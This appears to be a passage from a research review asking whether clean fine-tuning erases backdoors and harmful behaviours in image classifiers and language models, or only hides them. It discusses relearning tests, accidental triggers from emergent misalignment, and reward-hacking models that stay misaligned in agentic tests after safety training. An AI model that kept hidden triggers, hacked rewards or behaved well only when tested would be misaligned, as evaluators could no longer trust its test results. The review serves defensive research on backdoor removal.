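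Giving the model the opening of a correct explanation is a fairer test, as long as the opening doesn't reveal the answer. Sun and colleagues judged that the first 20% didn't reveal it. Given that much, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights recovered part of their performance. To recover fully on two of the tasks, models needed 40% to 80% of the explanation, depending on the model, and by then they may just have been copying the reasoning.

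*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) intervened on the activations instead of the prompt. Adding an activation pattern associated with the old task reduced forgetting, and so did subtracting the pattern for the new one. The subtraction result is more convincing evidence that the old ability was only hidden, because the new task's pattern shouldn't contain instructions for doing the old task.

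### Testing on facts the retraining never mentions

The best relearning tests retrain a model on some of what it has lost and then test it on the rest. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did this with invented people, so they knew exactly what the model could have learned. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as when someone was born. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

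Within 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered almost completely when they retrained the model after those 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained it at the end of the new task. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining can't have supplied the answers for the tested half. It must have restored the model's ability to use facts that were still in its weights.

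*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applied similar logic to methods for removing knowledge from language models. Retraining on some of the removed facts recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), even harmless retraining restored the target knowledge in most of the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back forgotten content.

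Zheng and colleagues also found that ten training examples lowered a Llama chat model's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and that ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. The original safety training had probably survived in some form, but the experiment doesn't show how many examples of refusals a model without that training would need to reach the same rate.

Holding out part of a backdoor in this way is harder, because most backdoors have only one response. Researchers could use a trigger that switches on many unrelated behaviours, retrain the model on some of them, and see whether the others return.

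### Two models with the same outputs

A model can retain the internal mechanisms for a skill even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until they almost matched. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised network to match the same outputs.

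All the models now behaved almost identically, but they learned Korean at very different speeds. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the fresh network took about as long as the English-only model. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction. Since the models had behaved almost identically before this training, the difference must have come from something left in the weights.

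This is stronger evidence than a comparison of attack success rates. Even if a repaired model matched a clean one on every triggered input in a test set, it could still need much less training to learn the backdoor. One reason, given in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), is that small changes near a model's output can sharply lower its scores while leaving its internal features intact.

### When relearning speed misleads

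Quick relearning doesn't prove that the original components survived. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned the neurons that represented certain concepts and retrained the model until it regained its performance. The concepts came back in other neurons. A model can therefore rebuild a behaviour from related features outside the original mechanism. For example, a language model that has lost a French backdoor may relearn it quickly because it still knows French.

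Slow relearning can also mislead, because an incidental difference between datasets can make a behaviour look permanently removed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove this behaviour, and the model then stayed safe when trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could make the model harmful again, and much of the apparent rapid improvement from the safe examples disappeared.

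Not every relearning test suggests that the behaviour was only hidden. *UNO* (2025) found that image generators that had unlearned a kind of handwritten digit produced it less readily after retraining than models that had never learned it. Models that had unlearned a feature of faces, however, relearned it more readily than their controls. Even the digit result may not show erasure, because a model that relearns a skill less readily than one that never had it may still be suppressing it.

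In most of the controlled tests, across image classifiers and language models, the mechanism behind a behaviour remained after the behaviour disappeared. Attack success rate alone therefore understates how much of a backdoor persists after fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on when researchers run the test. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay made the representations behind suppressed grammar rules disappear sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented their loss. They also found that a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language lost the behaviour before it lost the representations.

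Relearning tests don't show why the machinery survived. It may have received no gradient, or it may have changed in ways that didn't matter.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Training can also leave a harmful behaviour fully visible in some contexts while removing it from the ones developers test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous advice or praise Nazis.

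One proposed remedy is to mix the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. After this mixed training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the code data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%.

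The effect doesn't require code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A second remedy, further training on helpful conversations, is closer to clean fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful examples. Afterwards, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. Harmful answers were about ten times more common with the Python instruction, but their rate was still only 0.41%. The later training had therefore removed nearly all of the conditional behaviour too, so this result is much weaker evidence of persistence than the mixing experiments.

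MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, found a larger effect when they gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

These conditional behaviours are not backdoors, since nobody chose a trigger or tried to make one durable, but they show that a persistent trigger can arise without an attacker designing it. In the mixing experiments, the model learned from the two kinds of data to behave differently in different contexts, much as a model does from paired examples when researchers insert a backdoor. Later safety training can make a broad harmful behaviour conditional by correcting it only in some contexts.

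The overlap-times-error account predicts this second route. Safety training on chat prompts produces large errors while the model still misbehaves in chat, and the corrections spread to other prompts that overlap with the chat prompts. Once the chat answers are good, little error remains to drive further change, even if the model still misbehaves in coding or agentic work. Dubiński and colleagues offer a compatible hypothesis that fine-tuning creates both a general tendency and context-specific ones, and that the remedies mainly reduce the general one. They didn't measure gradients or internal overlap, so their work doesn't directly test either account.

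Accidental triggers are also hard to guess. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model won't show it without the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The unwanted persona then came back with that instruction and, in some runs, also when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. A model may therefore pass a test of standard questions only because none of them contained the trigger.

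## Trials that vary the conditions: when clean fine-tuning does erase a backdoor

Researchers have varied one condition at a time, such as the amount of data or the learning rate, to find out why clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others. Most of these trials used image classifiers or text encoders, which are language models that turn a text into a vector for a classifier to use. Few trials included a relearning test, so most can't show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed.

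### New data and repeated data

The three explanations predict different effects from extra data. If a backdoor survives because the model has little error left to correct, new examples should weaken it as long as the model gets some of them wrong, but repeating old examples should do little. If it survives because clean inputs overlap little with triggered ones, a larger dataset should weaken it by covering more varied inputs. If the trigger has its own features, which clean inputs never activate, neither more data nor more passes over the same data should have much effect.

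In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) put nine triggers into one copy of BERT and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. They counted how many copies of each trigger they had to insert into a review before the classifier gave the wrong answer. A higher count means that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more.

For most triggers, the number stayed about the same on small datasets and began to rise at 128,000 reviews. At that size the model had largely forgotten some triggers, including the word "serendipity", and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Training repeatedly on the same data had much less effect. Over 25 passes, most triggers weakened a little at first and then stopped changing. Accuracy on clean reviews was already above 94% after the first pass.

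Extra reviews and extra passes both add updates, so the number of updates can't be the main reason the larger datasets worked. But new reviews add error as well as variety, so the result fits the first two explanations equally well. Fine-tuning on new reviews that the model already classified correctly would help distinguish between those explanations.

Fine-tuning an image classifier on a large clean dataset does not always erase a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) used all the available clean images against four backdoors, and the backdoor loss stayed low for most of them, a sign that they had survived. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a classifier on a clean version of its entire training set. The trigger, a faint image blended into the photograph, still worked 97.8% of the time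 after 100 passes through the data. The network had already learned those photographs, so fine-tuning had little error to correct.

### Common words and words that matter

Shen and colleagues used nine ordinary words and 8,000 reviews to test whether common words make less durable triggers than rare ones, as they should if overlap with clean text erodes a backdoor. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the reviews and "useful" only 128 times, but after fine-tuning "the" still needed fewer insertions to change the classifier's answer, an average of 1.7 compared with 3.5.

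A word's importance to the task seemed to matter more than its frequency. Among sentiment words used as triggers, "bad" needed 14.8 insertions to activate the backdoor after fine-tuning, and "great" needed 8.4. "Can" needed only 2.1, though it appeared about as often as "great". "Disappointed" was an exception among the sentiment words, needing only 2.6.

This makes sense if overlap matters only when the error is consistent across examples. "The" appears in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the changes they produce in how the model processes the word may largely cancel. Reviews containing "bad" are more likely to change how the model processes that word in a consistent direction.

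The result doesn't rule out separate features. Shen and colleagues found that the backdoor needed a certain number of uses of "the", and the few in a normal review did not set it off. The effective trigger was therefore closer to an unusual density of the word, which clean reviews would rarely contain. The researchers also measured these words only after fine-tuning, so some may have been weaker triggers from the start.

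### Learning rate

A gradient of exactly zero produces no change at any learning rate. So if raising the rate removes a backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data must be changing something the backdoor depends on.

Sha and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affected whether clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor. At a rate of 0.0001, attack success was still high after 100 passes through the data. At 0.001 the backdoor faded gradually over 100 passes, and at 0.1 it was gone within one. The higher rates also reduced accuracy on clean images.

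The product of the learning rate and the number of steps could explain these results, so they don't show that a high learning rate has a special advantage. That product is the same for one pass at 0.1 and 100 passes at 0.001, which both removed the backdoor, and a tenth as large for 100 passes at 0.0001, which did not. The Llama trials are better evidence that a high learning rate has more effect than the product alone would predict.

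To limit the loss of accuracy, Sha and colleagues made the learning rate swing repeatedly between 0.0003 and 0.1, then lowered the peak, still training on ordinary clean images. This cut the blended backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 8.1%, with 93.7% accuracy. When they used only a tenth of the images, the success rate stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak to 0.3 made the smaller dataset effective too, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A smaller dataset also means fewer updates per pass, so the backdoor may have survived partly because the weights moved less, not just because there was less data.

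Even after an apparently successful repair, a network relearned its backdoor faster than one that had never had it. The researchers had reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, then retrained the network with the trigger in 10% of the images. The rate returned to 93.5% within two passes, while the network that had never had the backdoor needed seven to reach a similar rate.

### Poisoning rate and entangled features

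The poisoning rate is the share of the original training data that carries the trigger. In image classifiers, a higher poisoning rate often makes a backdoor easier to remove, whereas longer insertion generally made backdoors harder to remove in the Llama models.

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) inserted four kinds of backdoor into ResNet-18 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They then fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer on clean images amounting to 2% of the training data. Both methods worked at high poisoning rates, where training only the last layer brought attack success below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 1%.

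| Trigger | Attack success before | After training the last layer | After training the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Blended image | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Faint pattern that varies by image | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| Patch, with correct labels | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% |

The same difference between high and low rates appeared in two other network designs and on traffic signs.

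Min and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between the features of triggered and clean images. For the blended trigger, they mapped the features just before the last layer in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed their own cluster, but at 1% they were mixed in with clean images of the target class.

Here the backdoor with separate features was easier to remove, which conflicts with the simple separation account. That account predicts that clean training will leave a backdoor alone if the trigger has its own features and disturb it if the features are shared.

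Whether clean fine-tuning erases a backdoor may depend on how closely the features of triggered images match those of clean images in the target class. Suppose the target class is "airplane". If triggered images have nearly the same features as real airplanes, the last layer can't relabel one group without relabelling the other, so training the network to recognise real airplanes also keeps the triggered images in that class. If their features are distinct, the last layer can change its response to triggered images and still classify airplanes correctly.

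Clean data must still cause that change, which could happen if photographs of other classes weakly activate the trigger's features. Training the model not to label those photographs "airplane" would then also weaken the link from those features to that label. The clean input (1, 0.1) had this effect in the two-weight model. Overlap between clean inputs and the trigger's features can therefore protect a backdoor or erode it, depending on the direction in which the error on those inputs changes the weights.

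To test whether the features had to change, Min and colleagues gave the last layer new random weights before fine-tuning. When they trained the whole network, attack success averaged 53% across eight low-rate backdoors, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they froze the random layer and trained only the layers before it, the average was 15%. Both versions started with a large error, like the one the wrong labels produced in *Selective Amnesia*, so its size can't explain the gap. With the last layer frozen, the network could fit the clean images only by changing its features.

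### A simpler explanation for the poisoning rate

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 10%, attack success after clean fine-tuning increased and then fell sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean data less well, so clean fine-tuning has more to correct.

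One example is a backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at a rate of 10%. Fine-tuning changed the network's internal response to triggered images much more at the 10% rate.

The example may be a special case. This attack poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, every training image of that class carries the trigger, so the network had no clean examples of it to learn from. That alone could explain most of the missing accuracy, and it wouldn't happen with an attack that poisons images from all ten classes.

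Neither explanation fits every trial at a poisoning rate of 10%. Min and colleagues could remove the blended backdoor at that rate, but Sha and colleagues could not, perhaps because Sha's group used a learning rate at least ten times lower. The backdoor also survived in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. A feature map in that study still showed the triggered images in a cluster after fine-tuning, which the researchers took as the reason the attack survived. Min and colleagues took the same kind of cluster as a sign that a backdoor is easy to remove. Such maps can distort distances, and these conflicting interpretations suggest they are a poor basis for predicting whether a backdoor will survive.

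### The same fine-tuning against different backdoors

The sharpness study also shows how much the result depends on the backdoor, because it used plain fine-tuning with the same clean images against each of these attacks.

| Trigger | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 92.8% | 98.9% | 1.3% |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 91.8% | 93.8% | 1.7% |
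| Faint stripes, with correct labels (SIG) | 84.5% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Patch, with correct labels | 84.6% | 99.9% | 10.8% |
| Pattern generated for each image (Input-aware) | 94.0% | 98.4% | 65.9% |
| Blended image | 93.4% | 97.7% | 82.2% |
| Faint pattern that varies by image (SSBA) | 92.9% | 97.1% | 90.0% |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | 93.0% | 99.1% | 93.9% |

The two networks with the lowest starting accuracy lost most of their backdoors, and their accuracy rose to about 90%, which fits the explanation that error on clean images causes backdoors to be lost during fine-tuning. But the networks with the warping and low-frequency backdoors started with almost the same accuracy and attack success as each other, and fine-tuning removed one backdoor while hardly affecting the other, so such error can't be the only cause.

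The curvature of the backdoor loss before fine-tuning is another possible predictor of which backdoors survive, but at best a partial one. Wu and colleagues measured it for many of the same attacks. The loss was sharp for the patch and warping backdoors, which faded, and flat for the low-frequency one, which survived. However, it was also sharp for SSBA, which kept a 90% success rate, and flat for the stripes, which faded.

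### How many weights are free to change

Freezing weights tests the missing-gradient explanation in its plainest form, because the developer decides which weights receive an update.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, tested this on RoBERTa, a text encoder, with the same kind of backdoor that Shen and colleagues had put into BERT. They froze the original weights and trained one of three small additions: LoRA matrices, extra layers, or trainable vectors placed before the input. LoRA added only 0.47% of the total weights. Attack success was 100% with every method, whether the new task was classifying film reviews, news or offensive posts. This measure is generous because it counts a success if any of six triggers changes the answer. The average success rate for changing the answer to one chosen label, a stricter measure, was still 91% to 99.9%.

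Full fine-tuning, by contrast, moved the model's output well away from the backdoor's in the example they plotted, but they don't give matching success rates. Full fine-tuning can also fail to erase a backdoor. When Shen and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights, most of their triggers survived on the smaller datasets.

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored image encoder. Attack success was 99.8% when they froze the encoder and trained only a new classifier on top, but it fell to 12.7% within one pass over the training data when they trained everything. With a different pair of datasets, attack success was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen. Freezing the weights preserves the encoder's response to the trigger, but the new classifier may not turn that response into the wrong answer the attacker intended.

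Training fewer weights doesn't always help a backdoor survive. Min and colleagues removed the high-rate backdoors from ResNet-18 by training only its last layer, which contains about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, a much smaller share than LoRA added to RoBERTa. Survival seems to depend on whether the trainable weights include a connection that the backdoor needs and whether training on the clean data changes that connection.

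### Changing the task

Fine-tuning on a new task usually produces large errors at first, so it should weaken a backdoor more than further training on the old task would. The backdoor could still survive if it relies on separate features that the new inputs don't activate.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues trained a classifier on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian ones. They matched the ten Belgian classes to the German ones. An ordinary backdoor, learned from poisoned images, faded slowly, but one made by editing a trained network's weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the Belgian images.

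One possible reason is that training can make a backdoor stronger than it needs to be, while a hand-built one may stop working after a small change. The hand-built backdoors were also weaker in a separate test on CIFAR-10, where the trigger reduced accuracy to 19.6%, versus 10.1% for the ordinary backdoor. The traffic-sign trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how the attacker made the backdoor.

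The same study gives unusually direct evidence about separate features. In a third kind of backdoor, the trigger detector was part of the network's architecture and had no trainable weights. This backdoor survived fine-tuning and even complete retraining. But in some designs, clean images also set off the detector, so the other weights could learn to cancel the unchanged detector's effect.

Sha and colleagues used a larger change of task, from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to the ten of CIFAR-10. The patch backdoor's success rate fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one pass and to 22.1% after 100. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so little of the backdoor's effect was left. Most of the drop came in the first pass, when the network presumably had the most to correct.

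Cui and colleagues used film reviews to insert ordinary backdoors into language models, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews and afterwards on coding and mathematics. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, attack success fell to 70% after the clean reviews and below 30% after the other tasks. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, it fell from 87% to 4% and then to 2%. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, attack success was only 46% to begin with, and the clean reviews removed the backdoor completely.

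The clean reviews therefore did most of the erasing in two of the three models, even though they came from a task the models already knew. We can't use the second stage to measure the effect of changing the task alone, because the researchers mixed some of the old reviews into it. The models also had triggers of different lengths, so we can't tell from the results whether model size affects how well a backdoor survives.

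Cui and colleagues also tested a backdoor made by editing weights directly. Its success rate was between 48% and 55% after every stage in all three models. These figures may not show that the backdoor survived, even though they look high beside those for the hand-built traffic-sign backdoor. The reviews have only two possible labels, so if the backdoor's target was one of them, a model without any backdoor would also choose it about half the time.

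### Predictions and results

The table compares the simplest form of each explanation with these trials. The simplest form of missing gradients is that clean data change a backdoor only while the model makes errors on that data. For little forgetting, it is that more overlap always means more forgetting, and for separate features, it is that clean inputs never activate the trigger's features.

| Condition | Missing gradients | Little forgetting of unlike inputs | Separate features | Result, and where the explanations fail |
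|---|---|---|---|---|
| More new clean data | Fades while errors remain | Fades as variety increases | Survives | Faded in BERT. Separate features fail unless the larger dataset activated them. |
| More passes over the same data | Little effect once the model fits the data | Little effect once the model fits the data | Survives | Slight fading, then no change. All three roughly fit. |
| A common word as trigger | Fades if the word affects the model's errors | Fades faster than a rare word | Fades faster than a rare word | "The" lasted and "bad" faded. Word frequency is a poor measure of overlap. |
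| Higher learning rate | Fades faster, unless the gradient is zero | Fades in proportion to rate times steps | Survives | Faded faster. A zero gradient fails, and the Llama trials contradict strict proportion. |
| Higher poisoning rate, with more distinct trigger features | Fades if the model fits clean data less well | Survives better | Survives better | Often faded more. The last two fail, and error doesn't explain every case. |
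| Fewer trainable weights | Survives in frozen weights | Survives if outputs change less | Survives if the trigger's features are frozen | Survived with small additions to RoBERTa, but training the last layer alone removed some image backdoors. The number of free weights fails as a guide. |
| A new task | Fades quickly while errors are large | Fades more if the new inputs resemble triggered ones | Survives | Faded in most trials, at very different speeds. Separate features fail as a complete explanation. |
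| A different trigger, with similar clean accuracy | Similar fading | Depends on overlap | Depends on whether clean inputs activate the features | From almost complete removal to almost none. Clean error alone fails, and nobody measured overlap well enough to test the other two. |
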